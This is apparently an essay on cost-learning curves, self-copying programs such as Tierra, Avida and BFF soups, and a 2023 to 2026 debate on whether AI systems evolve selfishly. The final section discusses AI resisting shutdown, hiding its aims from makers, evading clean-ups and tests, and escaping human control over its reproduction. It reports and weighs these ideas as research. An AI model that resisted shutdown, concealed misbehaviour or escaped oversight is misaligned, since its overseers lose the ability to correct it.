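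Under a rival rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much people produce. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with what had happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

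The economist Devendra Sahal had explained why the two rules are hard to tell apart. If total production doubles every five years and cost halves every ten, then each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 0.71, and both rules fit equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, showed for 53 technologies that Moore's rule, with random shocks added, gives a good idea of how large forecast errors are likely to be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

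These records do not show why costs fall. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), on machines that make hydrogen from water, points out that in the standard curve the amount produced accounts for the whole fall in cost, although different components may get cheaper for different reasons. It adds that some technologies do not get cheaper as more are produced.

### Random trials on linked parts

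The economist John Muth proposed in 1986 that random search could produce Wright's curve. Suppose a workshop makes a single part and tries new methods at random. Each method's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the workshop keeps the cheapest it has found.

After n trials, the lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1). The n costs are random points that divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. The gaps all have the same average length, 1/(n + 1), and the lowest cost is the length of the first gap. The average is therefore 1/2 after one trial, 1/10 after nine and 1/100 after 99. Once n is large, doubling the number of trials roughly halves the average lowest cost, which is Wright's law with w = 1.

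Real costs usually fall more slowly. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explained the difference by linking the parts, so that changing one also changes the cost of others, much as a bigger bicycle wheel may need a new frame and brakes. Each trial in their model has three steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and for every part it affects.
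3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

If a part costs 0.1 and affects nothing else, a random trial has a one in ten chance of improving it. If two such parts must change together, their new costs must total less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2²/2, or one in 50. For three parts the probability is 0.3³/6, or about one in 220. McNerney and colleagues showed that if each change involves d parts, and very cheap methods are as common as in Muth's example, w eventually settles at 1/d.

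| Parts that change together | Chance of success when each costs 0.1 | Cost after each doubling of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% of what it was |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 71% |
| 3 | about 1 in 220 | 79% |

The figure for three parts is close to 80 per cent, the common real-world value. The number of parts does not affect the long-run rate. If some parts have more links than others, the parts that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost, and progress comes in occasional jumps with little change in between.

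The match with real costs is weaker evidence for random search than it looks. If very cheap methods are rarer than in Muth's example, w is smaller, and nobody has a good way to measure how rare they are. Total production is only a stand-in for the number of trials. Processes other than random search can also produce such a curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives it from how often a learner meets each kind of situation, and concludes that its shape depends mostly on how many rare situations there are.

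### Cheaper rockets

Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on 4,405 space launches between 1960 and 2025 for *From Sputnik to Starship*. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,900, or by 21 per cent for each doubling of the total payload launched. The random model gives the same rate for three linked parts.

Terzi and Nicoli then split the fall in cost into improvement within each family of rockets and the movement of payload from expensive families to cheaper ones. This split resembles the Price equation, with the movement of payload as selection and the change within families as transmission. Before 1995 the movement of payload accounted for the whole fall, and costs within families rose. Since then both have contributed, but the movement of payload has contributed more. Within a family, each doubling of payload cut costs by only about 6 per cent.

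So a curve that looks like steady improvement of one design came mostly from customers and governments choosing among designs. This is good evidence for selection in technology, but not for blind variation. SpaceX's engineers designed the Falcon 9, introduced in 2010, to be cheap, and the calculation counts its success as payload moving to it from other rockets. This measures how much choosing the Falcon 9 lowered the average cost, but doesn't show how anyone came to design it.

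### What foresight adds

Muth's formula gives a rough idea of what blind trial and error could achieve in the wheel experiment, where each chain had 25 trials. If a chain's members had set the weights at random and kept the best wheel, that wheel would on average have been among the fastest 4 per cent of all the arrangements (1/26 is about 0.04). A wheel with four weights is therefore an easy case for trial and error. A bow has many more features that affect one another, so by McNerney's reasoning blind improvement would be much slower. With three linked parts, a tenfold fall in cost takes about a thousand times as many trials.

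If every contest entry were an independent random attempt, the second would have one chance in two of taking the lead, the third one in three, and so on. Over about 2,400 entries, the average for a contest, the lead would change seven or eight times. In the real contests it changed about 126 times. Entrants could work from the leading entry and knew how to program, and these two advantages together produced about 17 times as many lead changes as blind guesses from scratch would. The contests do not show how much each advantage contributed, since even random changes to a good program might sometimes improve it. McNerney and colleagues left both advantages out of their model, and they say that an intelligent designer should do better than it.

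Donald Campbell would have replied that a programmer's skill came from earlier trials. That may be true, but the skill is no less useful now, and some of it comes from outside the technology. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes models such as Muth's and McNerney's for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

Science matters most when a tool starts to use a new physical effect, as in Brian Arthur's account of radically new technologies. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* compares the spear-thrower, which works by leverage, with the bow, which also stores energy in bent wood. People may still have discovered by accident that bent wood stores energy. Neither the wheel experiment nor the contests can show whether such discoveries depend on understanding, because the organisers fixed the task in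 advance.

Engineers can also change how the parts depend on one another. In McNerney's model, a thousandfold increase in trials cuts the cost to about a tenth if three parts must change together, but to about a thirtieth if only two must. An engineer who finds a way to separate the third part therefore speeds up every later improvement, including improvements by blind trial. Random trials cannot do this in the model, because it keeps the dependencies fixed.

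## Self-copying programs that evolve inside computers, 1990 to 2026

Engineers never built Moore's seashore plants or NASA's lunar factory, but a program needs only a computer to copy itself. In 1990 researchers began filling computer memories with self-copying programs, allowing errors in the copies and recording which versions spread. Barricelli had run selection on numbers in 1953, but fixed rules copied them. In the newer systems each program carries its own copying instructions, so the way it copies itself can evolve too.

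### Tierra

The American ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra in 1990. He devised a simple programming language in which an altered program often still runs, and used it to write an "ancestor" of 80 instructions. The ancestor worked out its own length, reserved that much memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy to run as a separate program. Tierra gave each program short turns on the processor and deleted old programs to make room for new ones when the memory filled up. It also occasionally altered an instruction at random. Because the changes were random and nobody chose which programs survived, this was natural selection in the same sense as in a flask of bacteria.

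Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reports that the programs evolved faster ways to copy themselves than Ray's method. One was to get shorter, which left less to copy, and some lineages shrank to 22 instructions.

Programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the copying routine and could not multiply alone. Tierra's language lets a program search nearby memory for a pattern and run the code it finds there, and these parasites ran the copying routines of longer neighbours. Programs that parasites could not exploit then spread, and hyperparasites later evolved that used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray had written no rules for these interactions, which made other programs the most important part of each program's environment.

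Ray thought self-replication was essential because it left open what counted as success. He wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". The parasites that evolved in Tierra support his view, but every run of the program eventually reached a state in which new variants were no better or worse than the old ones.

### Avida

In 1993 Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Chris Adami built a related system, Avida, in which a program earns extra processor time by doing calculations the experimenter has chosen. Richard Lenski, a biologist who studies evolution in bacteria, used it with Ofria, Adami and Robert Pennock to study how selection could build something that works only when many parts are in place (*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, 2003).

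Their target was a function called EQU, which compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs 1 wherever the digits match. Programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which was also the starting component in Arthur and Polak's circuits. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. They also rewarded eight simpler functions, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a function required.

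| Functions | NAND operations needed | Processor speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Each of 50 populations started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The logic function EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved.

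The populations evolved EQU by different routes, and no particular simpler function was essential. The first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by only one or two mutations but from the ancestor by many, and some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared. Arthur and Polak's circuits also depended on useful intermediate steps.

Avida is good evidence that blind variation can produce a function with many interdependent parts if the steps towards it are rewarded, but not that the world outside the computer supplies such steps. Taylor points out that the drive towards complexity came from the researchers, who chose the nine rewards. Like breeders, they decided which traits to favour, but they did so in advance and did not pick individual programs.

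### Why these worlds stall

According to Taylor's review, no virtual world had achieved open-ended evolution by 2014, meaning evolution in which new and more complex forms never stop appearing. He concludes that self-replication, heritable variation and selection are not enough by themselves to produce it. In 1970, after simulating an ecosystem, Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee had written that variation and selection "are not necessarily sufficient to produce an evolution process".

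Taylor traces the problem mainly to design. Success in Tierra ultimately depends on copying speed, so a program that has shed its spare instructions has little left to improve. New ways of interacting could create new opportunities, but Tierra's programming language allows few of them. It lets programs read and run their neighbours' code, which made parasites possible, but it rules out many other relationships. Living organisms also constantly change one another's surroundings because they have to gather materials and energy for their offspring, whereas Tierra's memory is an inert space.

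A Tierran program also remains a single string of code, run by a processor that cannot evolve. Life on Earth has repeatedly overcome such limits, in events that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called major transitions. In a major transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit, or a new way of passing on information arises. The evolution of many-celled bodies from single cells is one example.

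Population size may also matter. Most of these worlds held a few thousand individuals at most, although Avida had run with about 12,000. Taylor accepts that much larger and longer runs might do better, but doubts that population size alone explains the stalling.

Researchers have tried several remedies. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in simulated water and on land, with realistic physics. When he made pairs of them compete for a cube, each side's improvements put pressure on the other to improve. Taylor counts the results among the most impressive in the field, but Sims chose the goals. Creatures in John Holland's Echo and Larry Yaeger's Polyworld could collect resources, but evolution could not add to their fixed list of actions. In Polyworld, these were moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, lighting up and focusing their eyes.

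Other researchers returned to grids like von Neumann's. Christopher Langton's loops of 1984 copy themselves exactly, so they have no variants to select. The evoloops of 1999 removed this limit, and *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* describes them as the first grid patterns to evolve by variation and natural selection. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) gave every living cell of a grid its own tiny neural network, a set of 44 numbers that determines the cell's next state. A cell may take over a copy of a neighbour's network, with random changes. In 20 of 24 long experiments the population sustained itself for 1,000 generations. But settings that increased the variety of visible states reduced the variety of networks, and vice versa. In this system the program that runs the grid does the copying, so the method of copying cannot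 evolve.

### Copying that nobody wrote in

Tierra and Avida start with a working self-copier, so they do not show how the first one could arise by chance, which von Neumann did not try to explain either. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search. *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, asked whether such programs would also arise when random programs acted on one another.

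The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random characters each. Their main language, BFF, has only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible characters do nothing. In each round, the computer paired the programs at random and joined each pair end to end. It ran the result as one program for up to 8,192 steps, then cut it in half and returned the halves to the soup. A program can overwrite any part of the joined text, including itself. The researchers set no task and did not reward any behavior.

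For a long time, most of the soup looks random. If a program contains a loop that copies characters from its own half to the other, its partner becomes a copy of it, and both go back into the soup. One such program wrote its copy backwards, but the copy was still identical because the program was a palindrome.

Copies of one program make the soup much easier to compress, and the researchers used this to detect a takeover. With a small rate of random mutation, self-copiers took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and the share was about the same without mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, so the self-copiers were probably not there from the start. When the researchers planted one hand-written copier in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time, because partners and mutations often destroyed it first.

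The experiment's setup supplies much of what programs in the soup need to copy themselves. The computer runs every program, whatever it does, and always provides a partner to overwrite. BFF also has instructions that copy a character, much as von Neumann's reservoir had ready-made welders.

Whether self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single character can copy itself, and copiers took over almost all runs within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write took 60 characters, and none arose in billions of interactions. None arose in a variant where a copier needed only 25 characters either, although planted copiers spread quickly in both.

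### Mixing or luck

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. But they could detect a copier only after it had taken over, and its appearance and spread may have different causes. In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, built a detector that tests single programs. It runs a program through five generations with random partners and repeats this several times. The program counts as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 characters come through in the same places.

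They then compared the soup with random search. In one test, every program was new and fully random. In another, each character of an existing program had a 1 in 100 chance of changing, which is close to the rate at which interactions change characters in the soup. They also varied how likely the random process was to pick each character. The table gives the average number of programs they tested before finding a self-copier. The soup needed about 5 million.

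| Characters used | New random programs | Small random changes |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| As often as the soup writes them just before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other characters | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the character for 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The character for 64 helps because each program is 64 characters long, and a copier has to write its copy exactly that far away.

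Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for self-copiers, but their table supports a slightly narrower conclusion. At the soup's pace of change, random changes needed fewer programs than the soup only with the last two mixtures, which people chose because they knew how BFF works. With all characters equally likely, small random changes needed almost 90 times as many programs as the soup did. Interaction therefore helps a search that starts with no knowledge of the language, but a simple hint about which characters are useful helps more.

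Programs must still interact for self-copying to spread, since a program on its own has no other program to overwrite. The soup is a model of how self-copying can arise and take hold, but it is weak evidence that mixing causes it to arise.

### Copying and problem-solving together

A program that only copies itself has little practical use. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether random programs could evolve both to copy themselves and to do arithmetic. The experiment used 524,288 programs of 32 characters, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program must build multiplication out of additions.

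The researchers divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate, such as a square or a cube with other terms added. In each round a program goes through these steps:

1. It has a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one character.
2. It runs on three inputs, and passes if all three answers are right.
3. If it fails, it gets to interact with a probability of 0.3. If it passes, the probability is up to 1, less a small charge for the time it took. A program that solves its task in 128 of the 512 permitted steps has a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 128/512, or about 0.93.
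4. Its partner is usually a neighbour in the same group. One time in 20, it is any program in the whole population.

Programs interact as they did in the earlier soup. Passing the test gives a program more chances to copy itself, but the program still has to do the copying.

Both abilities evolved reliably. The first successful copiers used a long chain of instructions that moved two characters at a time and filled all 32 places, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. They were then replaced by copiers built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few characters, and the number of solved tasks rose. LDIR copiers also won when the researchers removed the reward for arithmetic, because mutations damaged them less often, but they took longer to spread. When the researchers banned LDIR and its closest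 relatives, the programs evolved a copying loop based on a weaker instruction. Without the arithmetic tasks, the shift to this loop was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

Selection for usefulness had thus changed how the programs copied themselves. Avida's rewards could not do this in the same way because its ancestor program already had an efficient copying method.

Occasional meetings between groups also let programs that had solved an easy polynomial spread into a group with a harder one and adapt there. Completely separate groups solved nothing beyond the simplest polynomials. When the whole population worked on one task at a time, in a group 32 times as large, it solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks across separate runs. Giving partial credit for near misses did not help. As in Avida, solving easier tasks helped programs evolve to solve harder ones, but here the programs found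 their own order through the 32 tasks, which the researchers still supplied.

In a control experiment, the system copied the programs without error, and random mutation was the only source of variants. These programs solved more of the hard tasks because they could use all 32 characters for arithmetic. Evolved copying produced a wider variety of routes to each solution, but not better solutions.

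### A language model that reproduces

In November 2026 the artificial life researcher Arend Hintze asked, in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, whether a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation. A language model predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. A model that copies its weight file produces an exact duplicate, so it replicates but cannot evolve. Hintze therefore made the model pass on a text, which he calls the genome, instead of its weights.

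A sealed program, "the box", prompts the model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out its genome one character at a time. The box runs the genome as a program, which builds a new model and trains it on the genome's own text. The box then prompts the new model. As in von Neumann's machine, the same text is both the instructions and the thing copied. The model draws each character at random from its predictions, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which act as mutations.

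The first genome was 1,791 characters long. Its model wrote 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, because almost any error breaks a computer program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the genome. In one line "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 offspring carried the change.

To test selection, Hintze built a model that copied itself poorly, with only 5.5 per cent of its offspring exact copies. Each of 100 models could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, which had to cover its training and a trillion operations for each offspring genome. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations, each of which disabled two of the settings that controlled training, accounted for the improvement.

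An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by speed alone. One mutant was very fast because it barely trained its model, and it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also made the weights the genome, so that a model's program copied its parent's weights and changed a few at random. Many of these populations accumulated harmful mutations until they could no longer copy themselves. Twelve populations evolved a program in which the line that made the mutations no longer worked, so their copies became perfect and evolution stopped. Selection favours accurate copying because most mutations do harm, and a program, unlike an organism, can make its copying perfect.

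The largest test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 600 million weights. Hintze first trained it to write a genome. The program in the genome then used the model to generate about two billion fragments of text and trained a new model on them, which took about two days on a rented processor. The child reproduced the genome almost exactly, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that a better-trained generation of 100 children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

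These results show that a language model can meet Lewontin's conditions if it is tiny or has been trained for the purpose. But the tiny models held little information beyond their own genomes, and being language models gave them no clear advantage. In one lineage, Hintze added a short table of letters that controlled a simulated player in a block-catching game, and selected only for skill at the game. The lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps, but a simple program that mutated the table directly improved just as fast.

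The box provided the computer, the prompt and the rules for drawing characters. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genomes. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze tried produced a genome whose offspring also reproduced.

### Is life computation, and does it grow by merging?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Google group behind the soup experiments, draws far larger conclusions from them. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's 2025 interview *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, he describes life as "what happens in a universe where computation is possible". He argues in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that DNA is literally a program, which cells carry out much as von Neumann's machine follows its description.

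Von Neumann's design shows that reproduction can work this way, and the soups add that self-copying can begin without a designer. But the soups cannot show that chemistry is computation, because everything in them is already a program and every program runs without having to gather resources. They also count against the simplest reading of his definition. SUBLEQ can in principle carry out any calculation, yet no self-copier arose in it. Whether one arises seems to depend on how short and easy to find the first copier is. He could reply that a larger soup or a longer run would have produced one. That is quite possible, but the explanation would then rely on chance and time.

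His second claim, as stated in the abstract of a lecture on Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), is that artificial life in his experiments evolves by symbiogenesis, the merging of small replicators into larger ones, rather than by the usual random mutation and selection. He is more cautious in Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, where he accepts Darwin's account but says that it "misses half of the story". He argues that mutations only adjust what is already there, while mergers create something more complex than its parts. His best example is the cells of animals and plants, which gained their mitochondria by merging. In another chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he says that the mergers in the soup have the same features as major transitions.

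Barricelli defended a similar view with his numbers, which could multiply only with the help of other numbers. Agüera y Arcas's soup has no such rule, so it is a fairer test, which Knierim and colleagues carried out. They defined a merger as a copying step that brings together characters that had not been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that built mergers on earlier mergers beyond a set depth. Self-copiers still appeared, and a limit of two delayed them only modestly. When they forbade all copying and let programs change characters only by adding or subtracting one, copiers still appeared in 40 per cent of runs after a very long time. But the limits did stop copiers from taking over the soup.

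Self-copying can therefore begin without merging, at least in BFF. The paper also says that interaction in the soup is not a good model of how organisms exchange genes. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors still believe, on other grounds, that such exchange is powerful in biology.

Two other experiments bear on whether complexity needs mergers. In Avida, programs that could do no logic evolved the logic operation EQU through mutation and selection, without merging. In the study by Cicala and colleagues, the programs that inherited exact copies and changed only by mutation solved more of the hard problems. But neither world allowed the kind of merger that produced complex cells, and neither became open-ended. Merging may well be one of the things such worlds lack, though the experiments so far neither establish this nor rule it out.

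Agüera y Arcas extends the claim to technology. A spear combines a stone point, a shaft and a binding, and a silicon chip combines many transistors. In each case, combining parts makes possible designs that no change to a single part could produce. In a conversation with Bratton about the book *What Is Intelligence?*, he says that Brian Arthur's account of technology describes "the same process".

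The resemblance holds for the source of new designs, as the patent record and Arthur and Polak's circuits suggest, although their simulation still needed selection. But the parts differ in a way that matters for major transitions. The bacteria that became mitochondria copied themselves before they joined another cell and then lost the ability to do so alone, whereas the stone points and shafts that people tied together never copied themselves.

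## The dispute over whether AI is bred or evolves on its own, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the self-copying programs in Tierra and the later soup experiments, which ran in isolated environments, the AI systems that people use every day do not copy themselves. Companies train them, test them and decide which ones to release, so their development is more like that of bicycles than that of bacteria. Since 2023 AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued over whether natural selection could shape these systems anyway, and how dangerous the result would be.

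### The argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, expected competition to push companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because these would be cheaper and more reliable than staff. People would check the work closely at first, but after months without a serious mistake they would stop checking to save money, and start giving AI systems open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that held back would lose to those that did not.

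Hendrycks then argued that such systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. They vary, because users adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, imitate successful ones and reuse data and methods that worked before. Some kinds spread faster than others, because more people buy or copy them. He thought web browsers had already evolved in this way. Internet Explorer died out, although Microsoft had made it hard to remove. Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology behind its rival, Chrome.

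Lastly, Hendrycks considered which traits spread. He called a system selfish if its behaviour helps it to spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has intentions. A system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, and one that only seems useful can sell as well as one that is useful. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that may never break it, so it will usually earn its owner more. Altruism does evolve in nature, mostly among relatives and among animals that return favours, but Hendrycks doubted that AI systems would evolve it towards people. He expected people to lose their influence over the next generation once AI systems began to design their successors, and a generation might last minutes.

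The argument's conditions are easily met, since even bicycles meet them, but the step from competition to selfishness is much less certain. Suppose a company earns £100 million a year with an AI system that obeys the law and £110 million with one that secretly breaks it, and that the fine is £300 million. If regators have a 5 per cent chance of catching the company each year, the law-breaking system earns £95 million a year on average, and companies should drop it. If the chance is 2 per cent, it earns £104 million and should spread. In this example, whether competition favours the law-breaking system depends on how well regulators can detect the crime.

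Hendrycks accepted that safety can be profitable but thought performance was taking priority. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas today's systems learn from data and acquire abilities their makers did not plan. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks proposed to counter selection by designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation.

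### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accepted that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argued that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His definition is broad enough to include dog breeding, but his conclusion follows only if nobody directs the selection. Hendrycks had ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection, as Godfrey-Smith does, because biological theory has little use for it. But the difference determines which traits spread. A wild animal that takes more than its share usually leaves more young, whereas a dog that bites people may leave none because its owner kills it or keeps it from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient.

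Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, while AI systems are completely domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

Not all biologists accept the test. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that species became domestic through many kinds of interaction, not only through human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. This does little to weaken Boudry and Friederich's argument, which depends only on who controls copying, whatever biologists call it.

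Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some dogs for viciousness, and an army that kept copying its most lethal AI would also be domesticating it. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selfishness will not appear by itself while people choose which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones.

They cite aviation and nuclear power to show that competition need not reward danger. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and lawsuits over the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight above Lockerbie helped to bankrupt the airline. Critics once predicted that rival nuclear suppliers would neglect safety until accidents became common, but nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy. These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but they do not show that competition produces it, because regulators imposed many of the standards in both industries.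 Passengers also notice when an aeroplane crashes, whereas the company in the example of the law-breaking AI profits because nobody notices the lawbreaking.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its inner workings are much harder to understand. But they note that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Their ignorance sometimes led to a poisonous new variety of potato, but it did not make crops selfish.

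They also consider the argument that a system could work out what its makers want and hide its real aims to survive selection. They call this argument close to circular, because a system needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them. For natural selection to produce those aims, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They allow that deception might arise in some other way, and add that survivors would take little comfort in knowing that natural selection was not the cause.

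They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve selfish traits if they began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. Domesticated animals go feral in a similar way when they regain control of their own reproduction. If the copies varied and computing power was scarce, selection would favour the systems that copied themselves best, and selfish traits would follow.

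Even so, they doubt that very intelligent systems would remain subject to natural selection for long, because such systems could plan their own successors. That is plausible for one system with no rivals, but if many systems plan successors and compete for the same computers, none of them controls the whole population, just as nobody planned the modern bicycle.

### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, independently came to similar conclusions in *The Resource Frame*, an essay on his site AI Prospects, which he revised in January 2026. Drexler thinks people expect AI to want to survive because every other intelligent thing they know evolved. An animal survives or dies as a whole, so every ability it has once served survival and reproduction. In AI development, selection acts on a model's weights, its architecture (the layout of its network)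 and the training procedure. Developers keep whatever does the task best, and none of these choices rewards a system for continuing to exist.

Training also differs from selection in how it uses failure. An organism that dies young contributes nothing more to its species. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors, so even a bad version provides information about how to make a better one. Teams also share successful ideas through publications and code, whereas bats cannot acquire the wings of birds. Many AI products consist of several models that run for one task and then stop, so there is no lasting individual to preserve.

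Drexler is right about training, but selection can act at more than one level. After training, companies and customers choose among whole models and products, and Hendrycks's argument is mostly about that choice. Selection at the two levels can favour different traits, as it does in Lewontin's mould. Even if training gave a model no tendency to preserve itself, the market might still favour products that customers find hard to abandon.

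Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals and fears that people will breed systems that please them too well. Companies have already selected social media programs to hold attention, and he blames these programs for addiction and political division. He adds that language models can imitate the desire to live and to gain power because they learn from text by people who have it. He thinks such imitation is easier to correct than a drive that organises everything an animal does.

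He also thinks the pessimists have more to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. This argument works against the claim that intelligence itself produces a drive for power. It does not address the view of Hendrycks, who granted that some developers might build well-behaved systems but argued that other systems would spread faster.

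### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels entered the dispute with a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Szathmáry had helped to develop the theory of major transitions. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems' surroundings do the selecting, and people gradually lose control. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral. The three researchers hold that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even among replicators as simple as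 the programs in Tierra.

They do not think a replicator needs to be clever to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple yet manipulates the mammals it infects. The three therefore treat human-level intelligence as an arbitrary milestone and care more about the point at which AI systems become complex enough to evolve greater complexity. This point resembles von Neumann's threshold for machines that build machines.

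A major objection to comparing AI with domestic animals is that breeding AI could weaken the breeder's control. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the animal or plant escape human control. AI developers select for intelligence, which is largely why people can control other species. A company might therefore decide on every copy and still gradually lose control by choosing the most capable version each time.

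Müller and his co-authors add that any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This can happen very fast. Suppose a million copies of a stray program are running on the internet and 100 of them can hide. If a clean-up deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, the share that can hide rises from 0.01 per cent to about 5 per cent.

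| | Ordinary copies | Copies that can hide | Share that can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first clean-up | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After it | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After growing back to a million | 952,000 | 48,000 | 5% |
| After a second clean-up | 952 | 24,000 | 96% |

This example assumes that the program copies itself. A company's model cannot copy itself back after the company deletes it, so the calculation does not apply directly when a company breeds its models. But testing has a similar effect on whole model lines, because a company that drops every version it catches misbehaving keeps the well-behaved versions and any whose misbehaviour its tests cannot detect.

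AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because a system can pass on what it has learned and can improve by design instead of waiting for a helpful mutation. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other species. A language model might work out which ability it lacked, find code that supplied it and add that code to itself. Above all, the three authors recommend that people keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

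### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry replied first in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), in May, and then in a letter that *PNAS* published in July together with an answer from the three authors. He gives his arguments at most length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and followed the exchange with another essay, *What Does AI Want?*

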